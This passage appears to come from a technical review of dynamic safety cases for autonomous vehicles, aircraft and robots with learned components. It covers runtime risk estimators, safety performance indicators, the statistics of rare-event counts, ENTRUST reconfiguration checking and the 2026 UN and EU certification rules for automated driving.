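| 1 (mildest) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 (most severe) | 1.96 | 1.67 |

The estimates clearly distinguished safer conditions from more dangerous ones. Over all 608 scenes, they also fitted the observed collisions better than a constant rate did, even though Hartsell and colleagues had set that rate to the observed average.

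For a safety case, the underestimates in mild conditions are more worrying than the overestimates above one collision a minute, which Hartsell and colleagues highlight. For scenes with an estimated rate x of up to 1.0, the fitted line for the observed rate is 0.848x + 0.159, so an estimate of 0.2 would correspond to about 0.33 actual collisions a minute. The simulated car hit something 0.83 times a minute on average, so the test provides little evidence of accuracy for a system that might have one accident in a million operations.

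The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs increase the processing time for each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. An aircraft at 25 knots travels about 2.5 m in the extra time. Hartsell and colleagues also smooth the estimated rate over 20 values. At 0.218 seconds per cycle, these span more than four seconds, twice the forecasting period for the taxiing aircraft.

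A preliminary trial used a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. After one thruster lost efficiency, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 once the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods account more fully for the surroundings and for how much evidence supports each estimate. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use a Bayesian network for the obstacle detector of a self-parking car. They choose its inputs by working back from hazards, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, to measurable conditions such as light, fog, rain and speed. Live measurements of these conditions give an average estimate of safe performance and a variance that indicates its uncertainty.

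They also use simulation results to adjust the boundaries of the operational design domain automatically. A person has to check such boundaries, because the printed rules can contradict each other. Under certain light and fog conditions, one rule puts any speed above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little rain. Both rules apply at 60 km/h in dry weather. The first may lack an upper limit only in the printed version, but software that used the rules as printed could not determine whether the car was in its domain.

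*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) discusses similar estimates for platoons, groups of vehicles that drive close together. It also covers conditional safety certificates, an older approach in which a system gives a guarantee only while stated conditions hold.

During a simulated drive, Herd and colleagues update their confidence in the traffic-cone detector described earlier. Software checks ten camera frames at a time and counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Confidence rises gradually while there are no violations. They deliberately depart from an ordinary Bayesian update so that confidence drops as soon as a violation occurs. In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because some were hidden, and confidence fell and then slowly recovered.

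In the published procedure, a frame without any cones counts as a success, so a long drive on an empty road increases confidence in the cone detector. A detector that missed four out of every ten cones in each frame would never cause a violation, although that miss rate is far worse than in the original tests. Counting frames this way also requires the true positions of the cones. The simulator supplies them, but a car on a real road would need another source.

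Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning. They also treat each group of ten frames as independent, although consecutive groups may show the same cones in the same light. They plan to relax this assumption.

### Checking each new configuration

Some systems can change their own configuration during a mission, and an estimate for the old configuration may not apply to the new one. ENTRUST, the method in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, checks the alternative configurations before the system switches. It has five stages before operation and two during it.

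In the first five stages, engineers model the system and its controller, verify the controller, fill in part of the assurance case, assemble the controller and deploy the system. During operation, the controller repeatedly monitors the system, analyses possible configurations, plans a change and carries it out. It then adds the evidence for the new configuration to the assurance case.

The main example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the water. It has four requirements:

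- at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 m travelled
- no more than 120 joules of sensor energy over the same distance
- the lowest combined cost of energy and travel time among the configurations that meet the first two requirements
- a speed of zero if the controller cannot find a suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate.

In one test, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 m/s with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one. Without a change, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 m.

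The controller put the new rate into its model and used PRISM to check 147 configurations (seven sensor combinations at each of 21 speeds). It rejected those that failed either of the first two requirements and chose the remaining one with the lowest cost function value, which used sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s. It then filled the blanks in the assurance case with PRISM's results and saved that version so that an auditor could later see why the vehicle changed its configuration.

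Calinescu and colleagues, who developed ENTRUST, verify the fourth requirement before deployment because it must hold whatever happens to the sensors. They check the controller with UPPAAL, a tool for systems with timing constraints. Each general property of the controller, such as freedom from deadlock, takes less than 12 minutes to verify. Checking all 147 configurations at runtime takes less than 1.5 seconds, within the two-second limit.

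The time needed to check every configuration grows exponentially with the number of sensors. With six sensors and the same 21 speeds, there would be 1,323 configurations. Even at 10 milliseconds each, checking them would take 13 seconds, so the vehicle would have to stop first. Calinescu and colleagues consider the present version of ENTRUST suitable for up to hundreds of configurations and suggest faster checking methods for larger systems. They also used ENTRUST for a currency-trading system with 64 configurations, and checking them took less than two seconds.

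The completed assurance case supports a narrower claim than its wording suggests. The formula for the first requirement uses the expected number of measurements, so a configuration passes if it averages at least 20 per 10 m, even if some stretches have fewer. ENTRUST also assumes that the underlying vehicle and its requirements are correct. If a sensor reports the wrong measurement rate, PRISM can correctly analyse a model that doesn't match the vehicle.

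ENTRUST does not restructure the argument, but *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes other researchers' work on changing the argument automatically when a system detects a hazard.

MoDALAS, a framework from Michigan State University, is designed for systems with learned components, which the ENTRUST examples lack. While the system runs, MoDALAS evaluates a goal model, a structured description of what the system must achieve, to determine whether the learned components are likely to meet their goals in current conditions. If they are not, the system adapts. On the taxiing aircraft, for example, such a framework might disengage the perception network in fog and bring the aircraft to a stop.

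### Sending the measures to ground control

A remote operator also needs to know when the assumptions of an assurance case are no longer reliable. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues connect the case for a group of NASA rovers to the operators' screens. The rovers, part of the Troupe project, explore and map an area together. A rover with a wrong estimate of its position may hit an obstacle or get stuck waiting for a better estimate.

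The connection has four steps:

1. In AdvoCATE, engineers use a bow-tie diagram to identify what to measure, such as the number of position errors.
2. In FRET, a tool for writing requirements in restricted English with an exact meaning, they state each requirement. One is that if the quality of the position signal becomes critical, it must improve within one second.
3. Two sets of tools, Ogma with Copilot and R2U2, turn the requirements into monitors that run on the rover.
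4. The rover sends the results to Cosmos, the ground control software, which displays them.

In an experiment, engineers left a rover on a table for a minute and then moved it around. The monitor for invalid positions reported violations when the position and speed estimates were clearly unreasonable. Signal quality dropped at times but became critical only during start-up.

Sljivo and colleagues call these results assurance measures, but they are counts and trends, not the probabilities that Asaadi and colleagues calculate. The engineers initially assumed that two of the rover's barriers would each catch 99% of large position errors. A count of the errors caught cannot confirm this, because nobody knows how many got through. To measure the share caught, the rover would need an independent record of its true position.

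In the demonstration, operators could see the results in Cosmos, but the assurance case did not update with them. Sljivo and colleagues leave that to future work. R2U2 also ran only once a second, which would be slow for the taxiing aircraft, so ground control is better suited to following trends than to preventing an immediate deviation.

### What assures the estimator

An estimator that can stop an aircraft is part of the safety case and needs its own evidence. Asaadi and colleagues separate the validity of their Bayesian model from the reliability of the software that runs it. They offer the sensitivity and specificity results as evidence of validity. They leave the software's reliability mainly to future work, but argue that the model is simple enough to inspect and formally verify. They also propose applying their method to the estimator, as they would to any other component.

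Sensitivity and specificity cannot show that the probabilities are correct. Suppose a model gave a 31% chance of a deviation whenever the aircraft was out of bounds and 29% whenever it was within bounds. With a threshold of 30%, it would score 100% on both measures, even though both probabilities would be far from correct.

A calibration test would reveal this. Engineers would collect all the moments when the model gave, for example, a 5% chance of a deviation and check whether a deviation occurred in about 5% of them. In 1,000 independent cases, they should find about 50 deviations, and a result outside 36 to 64 would be suspicious. Hartsell and colleagues did a test of this kind when they compared estimated and observed collisions. Asaadi and colleagues report no equivalent for the taxiing aircraft, so there is little evidence that its 95% figure is accurate.

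Model checking can provide another kind of evidence, and Asaadi and colleagues mention it as a possible way to check properties of their models. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows that it is feasible for a simple probabilistic model of a taxiing aircraft, with and without a runtime guard. With N = 30, PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to calculate the probability that the guarded aircraft would go too far from the centreline. However, a further analysis of the confidence in such results, which accounts for the limited data behind the model, could not go beyond N = 4 within two hours.

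Proof and testing can justify trust in the software that runs an estimator. For the NASA rovers, the Copilot tools generate monitoring code and a formal proof that it behaves as specified. The code also runs in predictable time and limited memory. Calinescu and colleagues tested the program that runs ENTRUST's controller models. They trust the checking tools partly because those tools have a long record of successful use.

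None of this would correct an estimator built from unrepresentative data. The neural network and the Bayesian model could both misidentify a strip of sealant as the centreline, and correct code would then calculate a high probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline. To find such errors, engineers need the aircraft's true positions on real runways, measured without the wing camera.

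## Revising the case from operating data

An estimator on board has about two seconds to prevent a deviation, but engineers on the ground have weeks and can use the records of a whole fleet. They can therefore check whether the causes, barriers and probabilities in the safety case still match the aircraft in service, which they could not do from a single mission.

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed making this check part of the case in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). Habli illustrates the need for it in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* with pages from a Boeing 757 handbook, first as printed and then with the pilots' notes on them. A safety case based on the printed pages could describe a procedure that crews no longer follow exactly.

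The proposal is a cycle of four activities. The last column of the table gives an invented example.

| Activity | What engineers do | For the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | List the sources of doubt in the case and link each to something measurable | Markings may be hidden more often than the case assumes |
| Monitor | Collect data on those variables | Count the taxi operations with hidden markings |
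| Analyse | Compare the data with thresholds and update confidence in the claims | The count is twice the assumed rate |
| Respond | Change the system, the case or both | Stop taxiing at dusk until someone repaints the line |

Engineers write some of the responses in advance as update rules, and Habli gives two examples. Under one, if air traffic becomes denser than the case assumes, software deletes the branch of the argument that relied on the assumption. Under the other, if confidence in a claim falls below a limit, software gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence and decide whether to change the argument.

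No list of doubts will be complete, but Habli argues that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually exists, though it is hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety performance indicator as a performance metric that relates specifically to safety. Koopman and Kane found this too loose. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), they require an indicator to have a measured value, a threshold and a claim in the safety case that depends on comparing the two. A 1% rate of missed detections on one camera is not an indicator until someone has worked out what rate is acceptable, given the other sensors. Smooth cornering is not a safety indicator unless a claim in the case depends on it.

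Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as a single sensor missing a pedestrian. For the taxiing aircraft, runway excursions are a lagging indicator and failures of perception failover are a leading one.

When the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the engineers have to find out what their argument missed. But Koopman and Kane point out that if the case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, a single incident may be the one allowed. Engineers need the whole fleet's history to tell whether incidents exceed that rate.

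### Practical drift

Denney and Pai use indicators to detect practical drift, the gradual loss of safety margins as people make small trade-offs that each seem harmless. An airport might want aircraft to spend less time on the runway, so the operator lets the network keep control a little longer before perception failover disengages it. Nothing goes wrong, so the change stays, and later someone relaxes another barrier. Each uneventful month makes the new settings look safer, although the risk has increased.

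Denney and Pai add a safety measurement basis to the case. Its measures are directly observable quantities, such as the aircraft's position. Engineers use them to calculate metrics, such as the number of failed disengagements. An indicator combines a metric with a threshold and an exposure, for example at most one excursion in a million taxi operations. Links connect each indicator to the events and barriers of the bow-tie diagram and to the claims, assumptions, requirements and evidence in the case.

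A limit for the whole system has to be divided among operating conditions. In Denney and Pai's example, the overall limit is one excursion in a million taxi operations. Because 10% of operations take place in the dusk scenario, they set the limit there at one in 100,000. A million operations would include 100,000 at dusk, so this limit uses the whole allowance and leaves none for the other 900,000. To give dusk only half the allowance, the limit should be one in 200,000.

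Their numerical example follows perception failover from flight tests into service. They describe what is known about a barrier's integrity, its probability of working when needed, with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on the counts of successes and failures. If the barrier worked in s of t tests and then in y of n operations, the updated estimate of its integrity is:

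(s + y) / (t + n)

The table follows the example through. The risks are per million taxi operations in the dusk scenario.

| Stage | Data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Failover worked in 24 of 32 | Integrity 0.75, overrun risk 16 |
| Failover relaxed in service | 4 failures in 10 operations | Integrity 30/42, or 0.714 |
| Hidden markings recounted | 4 more cases in 10 operations | Probability rises from 0.05 to 0.067, overrun risk 24 |
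| Emergency braking also relaxed | Integrity falls to about 0.96 | Overrun risk about 240 |

After the first change, the overrun is still in category 4D of the risk matrix, so an engineer who looked only at the matrix would see no difference. Denney and Pai therefore also divide the current risk by the approved baseline to get a risk ratio, which is 1.49 here. They suggest plotting this ratio over time and treating a rising trend as a sign of drift.

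The second change multiplies the baseline risk by 15 and breaches the target. At 240 overruns per million dusk operations, an operator would still have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 of them without an overrun.

The method works only if engineers keep counting failures against the original requirement. If they redefined a failed disengagement to suit the relaxed setting, they might no longer count the four failures.

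Denney and Pai offer the numbers as illustrations, and they aren't entirely consistent. The baseline risk of 16 per million is above the dusk limit of 10 per million, although the example assumes that the baseline meets the target. The count of successes is also doubtful. Denney and Pai treat the six operations without a failure as successful disengagements, but when they update the probability of hidden markings, they assume that the markings were hidden only in the other four. Unless something else required failover in those six operations, the barrier was needed only in the other four and failed each time. The integrity would then be 24/36, or 0.667, and the probability that the markings are hidden and failover does not work would be 78% above its original value, compared with 52% in the published calculation.

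An operator can avoid this mistake by recording demands on a barrier separately from operations. The difference would be even greater in ordinary service, where the markings are usually visible, so a broken barrier could be counted as succeeding thousands of times.

### Keeping the indicators and the argument together

Indicators and arguments can also stop matching each other. Engineers might delete a goal but keep its indicator, or add a claim about a barrier that nobody measures. Denney and Pai outline a formal condition to prevent this. The condition assumes an argument that works back through the bow-tie diagram, in which the risk of each consequence is acceptable if the causes are as rare as stated and the barriers work.

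Let F be an operation that extracts the indicators from an argument, and G one that builds a skeleton argument from a set of indicators. The condition has two parts:

F ; G ≤ I

G ; F = I

The semicolon means "followed by", and I means "no change". If a tool extracts the indicators from an argument and builds a new argument from them, the first line requires the result to be the original or a simpler version of it. The original may contain extra reasoning, but it must contain the reasons for measuring each quantity. If a tool builds an argument from a set of indicators and then extracts the indicators, the second line requires it to get the same set back.

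A tool with both operations could compare the indicators in the argument with those running in the fleet and list the differences, but it would not find a hazard missing from both. If nobody has thought of the sealant strip that looks like the centreline, the argument has no goal for it and the fleet has no counter for it, so the two are consistent. Denney and Pai's condition also does not yet cover changes to the bow-tie diagram itself, such as replacing a barrier.

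### How a count can mislead

The limit of one excursion in a million operations looks clear, but chance has a large effect on such small counts. If excursions are independent and the expected number is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of at most one:

P(0 or 1) = e<sup>−λ</sup> (1 + λ)

| True rate per million | Chance of breaching the limit | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 91% |
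| 1 (exactly on target) | 26% | 74% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 96% | 4% |

An aircraft exactly on target breaches the limit in about a quarter of such periods, and one three times worse stays within it in a fifth of them. Over five periods, the aircraft on target has a 78% chance of at least one breach. An engineer who rewrote the argument after every breach would soon be revising a sound case.

Counting excursions over more operations would much better separate an aircraft that meets the target from one with three times the target excursion rate. With a limit of 15 excursions in ten million operations, the first would exceed the limit about 5% of the time, and the second would stay within it about 0.2% of the time. But a hundred aircraft that each taxi ten times a day would need 27 years to complete ten million operations.

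Leading indicators give an answer sooner because they count more common events. Suppose the case expects one violation of the 2 m limit per 1,000 operations, or about 30 a month for the same fleet. With a threshold of 40 violations a month, the fleet would exceed the threshold by chance in about 3% of months. If the true rate tripled, it would almost certainly exceed the threshold in the first month. The weakness of these indicators is that more violations may not mean more harm. An aircraft could cross the 2 m line more often and still recover every time, so engineers need separate evidence that excursions increase with violations.

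Small samples affect leading indicators too. For perception failover, Denney and Pai set a limit of two failures in ten operations, deliberately stricter than the performance in the flight tests. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time would breach this limit in 47% of periods with ten demands, and would fail four or more times in 22% of them. The four failures in the example are therefore weak evidence of change. Knowing that the operator altered the setting is stronger evidence.

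The threshold rule in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a 2023 slide deck by Denney, Menzies and Pai with the same title as the 2020 article, has a similar problem. If the case gives an event probability p, engineers expect it kp times in the next k missions. They need not update p unless the count exceeds that number, rounded to the nearest integer. With p = 0.05 and k = 100, the threshold is five, and the count will exceed it 38% of the time even if the true probability is still 0.05. If engineers update p only when the count exceeds the threshold, the estimate can rise but never fall. This errs on the safe side, but over the years it would make a stable system appear to be getting worse.

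An indicator can also stay below its threshold because its sensor has stopped working. Herd and colleagues mention a proposal by Ratiu and colleagues for "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. A simple one would check that each aircraft has reported data in the past week.

### An immediate penalty for violations

The opposite problem arises when a claim already rests on a lot of test data, because a few bad results in service hardly change the total. For example, the claim about the performance of Herd and colleagues' motorway cone detector has a belief of 0.956, based on 2,440 test results.

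Suppose that three frames in one of the monitor's ten-frame windows are violations. The window alone gives a belief of 7/12, a disbelief of 3/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12 for the statement that the indicator holds. Adding these ten results to the 2,440 from testing lowers the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. If results are simply counted in this way, the detector would have to fail in 152 frames in a row before the belief fell below 0.90.

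Herd and colleagues wanted a violation to have an effect at once, so their rule has two steps:

ω′<sub>claim</sub> = ¬ω<sub>SPI</sub> ⊠ (ω<sub>claim</sub> ⊕ ω<sub>SPI</sub>)

Each ω is an opinion consisting of belief, disbelief, uncertainty and a base rate. The operator ⊕ is cumulative fusion, which adds the evidence from the window to the existing evidence. The operator ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so ¬ω<sub>SPI</sub> expresses how strongly the evidence from the window counts against the indicator. The operator ⊠ then uses ¬ω<sub>SPI</sub> to move belief in the claim to disbelief, leaving uncertainty unchanged.

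The 2026 paper describes this last step in words and takes the operator from the group's earlier work. In the simplest version, the share of belief that moves equals the window's disbelief, which is a quarter here. The table shows the result.

| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| After fusion | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| After the penalty | 0.716 | 0.283 | 0.001 |

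The drop is now easy to see. Recovery is slow because each clean window again adds only ten results to a very large total. In this version, the belief would take about 450 clean windows to return to 0.90.

However, the result is no longer a Bayesian probability. The combined counts still suggest a success rate of about 95%, so 0.716 does not estimate that rate, and engineers cannot check it against later detections. The belief also depends on where the windows begin and end. If the same ten frames formed two windows of five, with all three violations in the first, the belief would end at about 0.55. Because penalties accumulate, one violation in every window would reduce the belief to about 0.4 after ten windows, although 90% of the frames had met the threshold.

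The test and monitoring counts also use different units (cones and frames, respectively), so a frame in which the detector found four of five cones has the same weight as one cone found in testing.

Discounting the old evidence would also make the claim more responsive. Moving a fifth of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty, as in the earlier example, would make the test data count for only about eight observations. Simple counting over the same window would then raise disbelief from about 0.035 to 0.17 without a penalty. It seems better to discount the test data openly and keep a separate alarm for violations than to combine them in one number that is neither a probability nor an alarm.

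The monitor also relies on the simulator for the true positions of the cones. On a real road, people could label recorded frames afterwards, soon enough to revise a safety case but too late to apply a penalty during the drive.

Herd and colleagues suggest responding to a drop in confidence only if it lasts for a set time or number of observations, so that the system does not switch back and forth. They also suggest that engineers update claims about outcomes, such as accident rates, separately from claims that depend on early warnings, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Finally, they suggest that old evidence could lose weight over time if no new evidence replaces it.

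### Whether the argument itself should change

According to Denney, Menzies and Pai, engineers should not often update the argument in a traditional, static safety case, and a revision after the system enters service means that the argument was invalid from the start. Their own dynamic approach includes updates to the argument and the bow-tie diagram as well as to the numbers. In their tool, a solution can carry a condition, such as a signal having arrived in each of the last three time steps. The tool checks the condition against live data and colours the goals above the solution green, orange or red.

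They offer two rules for when a parent goal turns red. The strict rule turns it red if any sub-goal is red. The permissive rule also requires that none of the other sub-goals is green. With one red and one green sub-goal, the permissive rule gives the parent no colour, because the conditions for green and orange fail too. The strict rule is the right one for a goal that needs all its sub-goals.

Some researchers want software to build parts of the case while the system is operating. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* calls for the automated development and assessment of safety cases at runtime for systems that reconfigure themselves. DMSC stands for dynamic modular safety cases, in which each component comes with its own part of the argument. Diemert describes an application in which people write the modules in advance, each with its assumptions and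 guarantees, and software joins them during operation.

Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge (2023) go furthest, proposing in *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems* that a self-driving car should generate new claims from its sensor data with language-processing software, possibly including large language models. Other learned software would predict dangerous situations that the designers had not foreseen, and the case's structure would then change automatically to address them. This is a research plan without results, and Belle and colleagues acknowledge that runtime verification may be too slow for driving.

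How much of the argument should change depends partly on the system. Diemert describes two complementary ideas. Continuous assurance grew out of the need to release new product versions quickly, and perpetual assurance is for systems that adapt themselves in operation. A fixed argument suits an aircraft whose design stays the same between approvals much better than it suits an underwater vehicle that switches sensors mid-mission. *Architecting Trustworthy Self adaptive Systems* (2019) explains that ENTRUST therefore produces a new version of the case with every reconfiguration. The reasoning stays the same across versions, and only the evidence used to fill the argument's blanks changes.

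An argument that has been revised was not necessarily wrong, contrary to the traditional view. Suppose an airport resurfaces its runway and the new surface causes the network to make errors. The old argument may have been good for the old surface, but its premise that conditions are inside the operational design domain no longer holds, and the engineers may need a new argument for the new conditions. Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which comes from changes within the system, from drift in its surroundings.

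Denney and Pai expect software to make some changes to the system and its case, and people to make others. It is sensible to divide the work by whether a change weakens or strengthens the case. If software removes a claim because its assumption has failed, the case becomes weaker and the system can respond cautiously. But if software writes a new reason to continue, it strengthens the case with reasoning that nobody has reviewed and that may rest on the same camera images that caused the doubt. It is therefore reasonable to let software update values, replace evidence, withdraw claims and select modules that people have already approved, while a person reviews any new reasoning before it is added.

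Diemert describes a compromise from an industrial rail project, safe.trAIn. The development tools automatically add new test evidence to the case, and an independent authority assesses each version, focusing on the latest changes.

### Choosing a response

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy stress that monitoring should show when a response is necessary, because autonomous systems and their surroundings are likely to change more in operation than conventional ones. The response has to be proportionate to the risk. In their 2023 slides, Denney, Menzies and Pai compare the new risk estimate with the target. If the risk has risen but is still below the target, the operator can improve the weak barrier or accept the risk. If it is above the target, the operator should stop operating the system and reassess the design.

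In their scheme, if every measured cause and barrier is performing as expected but the consequence is becoming more likely, the design is incomplete. For example, an unlisted sealant strip would produce more excursions with no failing indicator to explain them.

The following rule builds on that scheme and covers the four usual responses, in order of urgency:

1. **Restrict operation** if the updated risk is above the target, if a barrier is known not to work, or if harm is rising without a known cause. Do this before looking for the explanation, and limit the restriction to the affected conditions if the data clearly identify them.
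2. **Log the result and keep counting** if the risk is below the target, nobody has changed the system, and a system performing as the case assumes would produce a count at least as bad in more than 5% of periods. If the count is less likely than that, investigate.
3. **Retrain the network** if the investigation traces the problem to its errors inside the operational design domain. Retraining will not repair a dirty lens or a barrier that somebody has relaxed.
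4. **Seek re-approval** before lifting a restriction if the remedy changes the system, the permitted conditions, a safety threshold or the reasoning in the case. A retrained network always falls under this heading, because the old test results do not automatically apply to it.

The 5% figure is a judgement, and engineers should set it before they look at the data. With 100 independent indicators, it would produce about five investigations per period by chance. An actual excursion needs an investigation whatever the count.

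The table applies the rule to invented findings for the taxiing fleet.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| 34 violations of the 2 m limit in a month instead of 30, with nothing changed | Log it: chance alone would produce this about one month in four |
| Failover fails 4 times in 10 after the operator delayed it | Restore the original setting, and seek re-approval if the operator still wants the delay |
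| Large estimation errors on one resurfaced runway push the risk above the target | Close that runway to automatic taxiing, collect images, retrain and seek re-approval |
| More excursions at dusk, but every cause and barrier is on target | Stop automatic taxiing at dusk, find the missing cause, add it to the case and seek re-approval |

A restriction also stops the collection of the kind of data that prompted it. Once the fleet stops taxiing automatically at dusk, the dusk indicators will record no failures, but that isn't evidence of improvement. The evidence for lifting the restriction has to come from supervised trials at dusk, with enough demands on the barriers to show that the repair worked.

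## Using the case in certification

A fleet operator that wants to lift a restriction needs permission from an authority. The newest rules for self-driving road vehicles require the manufacturer to submit a safety case. Aviation authorities mostly still want evidence that software meets a list of objectives, and their plans for learned components are at an earlier stage. Researchers have proposed permissions that widen or narrow as the evidence changes.

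### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, approved two texts with the same technical requirements. They cover systems that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain, but not driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks these regulations, lists cars, buses and lorries among the vehicle categories for the first text.

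The two texts have different legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulations under this treaty bind the countries that apply them, and that those countries accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty, whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. It has no effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so must tell WP.29 why, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

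Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although news reports in June described it as adopted. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect after that unless more than one-fifth of them do. This fits the January 2027 date that a UN official gave in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. In July, Connected Automated Driving predicted in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) that it would take effect within about a month, which was much too early. The global regulation had no such waiting period, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, established it by consensus on the day of the vote.

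Both texts require the manufacturer to show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. According to Inside Global Tech, the manufacturer needs a documented safety case and a safety management system. The case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, and the management system is the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. UN News (2026) adds that the management system must cover the driving system's whole life and undergo audits. Evidence for the case comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An approval authority or a designated assessor then reviews the case.

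The rules require claims, arguments and evidence but no particular notation, so a case generated from a design model or supported by machine-checked proofs would probably qualify, as long as the reviewer can follow it. The rules are stricter about simulation tools. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, complains that some of them cover the qualifications of individuals who work with those tools.

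Retraining a network changes an approved vehicle, and under UN vehicle regulations the manufacturer normally has to report such a change to the authority, which decides whether the approval still covers it. An earlier regulation, No. 156, already requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects an approval. A change in the surroundings is harder to detect because the vehicle stays the same. The new rules address this through monitoring and reports of serious events to the authorities. However, the Alliance finds it unclear how a manufacturer may change the operational design domain after certification.

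The Alliance supports the global regulation but objects that "competent and careful" has no measurable baseline. A safety case can supply one. The stop-sign example did so by starting from how many stop signs a careful driver would miss in 1,000 miles. But each manufacturer could then choose its own baseline, and two authorities might disagree about whether that baseline was strict enough.

Another clause in the draft stated that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". No test record can establish such an absolute claim, because more miles without a collision lower the upper limit on the collision rate but never bring it to zero. The Alliance sensibly prefers a standard based on avoiding unreasonable risk, which the draft already contained as a general principle.

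Some of these gaps may close. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on evidence and interpretation, which its drafters planned to restructure for a meeting in September 2026. The working group expects to finish amending both texts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate UN group is drafting a reference document on AI. The draft treats data as a safety-relevant engineering product and includes assurance arguments.

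### Other rules for road vehicles

European Commission Regulation 2022/1426 already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. Manufacturers must document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. They must also have a safety management system and report on the vehicles in service. These requirements amount to a safety argument, although the regulation's term for the central document is "safety concept".

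The regulation gives an indicative target of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation and lets manufacturers justify other measures. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the taxiing aircraft, showing from operation alone that the target is met would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than eight years for a thousand vehicles each running ten hours a day. The regulation can therefore only work if authorities accept arguments that combine several kinds of evidence.

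Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also compares the vehicle with careful and competent human drivers. The government must set out safety principles, and it opened a call for evidence on them in 2025. Further regulations determine what a developer has to submit. Authorities can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, so they can narrow it when the evidence gets worse.

Earlier British proposals describe the argument in more detail, but they are not law. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) proposed two safety cases for low-speed automated vehicles, one from the manufacturer and one from the service operator. This division suits learned components because the manufacturer knows how the network was trained, while the operator is more likely to hear that a road has been resurfaced. Under the framework in TRL's *In-use monitoring of AVs*, a regulator sets minimum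 monitoring requirements, and the manufacturer's safety case must specify any further monitoring that its arguments need.

UL 4600, the standard that defines safety performance indicators, is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, it establishes a claim-based case for the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes behind them. The third edition, published in 2023, extended the standard to self-driving lorries. The standard does not set a pass mark for safety, so a company that follows it may still have to defend the level of risk it chose as acceptable.

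In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which the law requires to be objective. The Alliance argues that a compulsory safety case would regulate a company's internal process without setting a minimum level of performance, and that third-party review would still depend on personal judgement. These criticisms of safety cases are fair, but a driving system faces far more situations than a fixed set of tests can cover, so somebody also has to judge whether the tested situations are enough.

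### Aircraft with learned components

DO-178C does not require an assurance case for aircraft software. Its supplement DO-333 lets developers meet certain verification objectives by mathematical proof. However, developers of learned components still have no way to trace network weights to detailed requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative called learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper sets objectives for the data, the training process and the verification of the trained model. In November 2025, EASA opened consultation on its first proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07), which do not bind manufacturers at this stage.

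The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation products that contain machine learning. They have concentrated on models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before deployment, as the taxiing network does. A network that adjusted its weights during each taxi operation would not fit this description.

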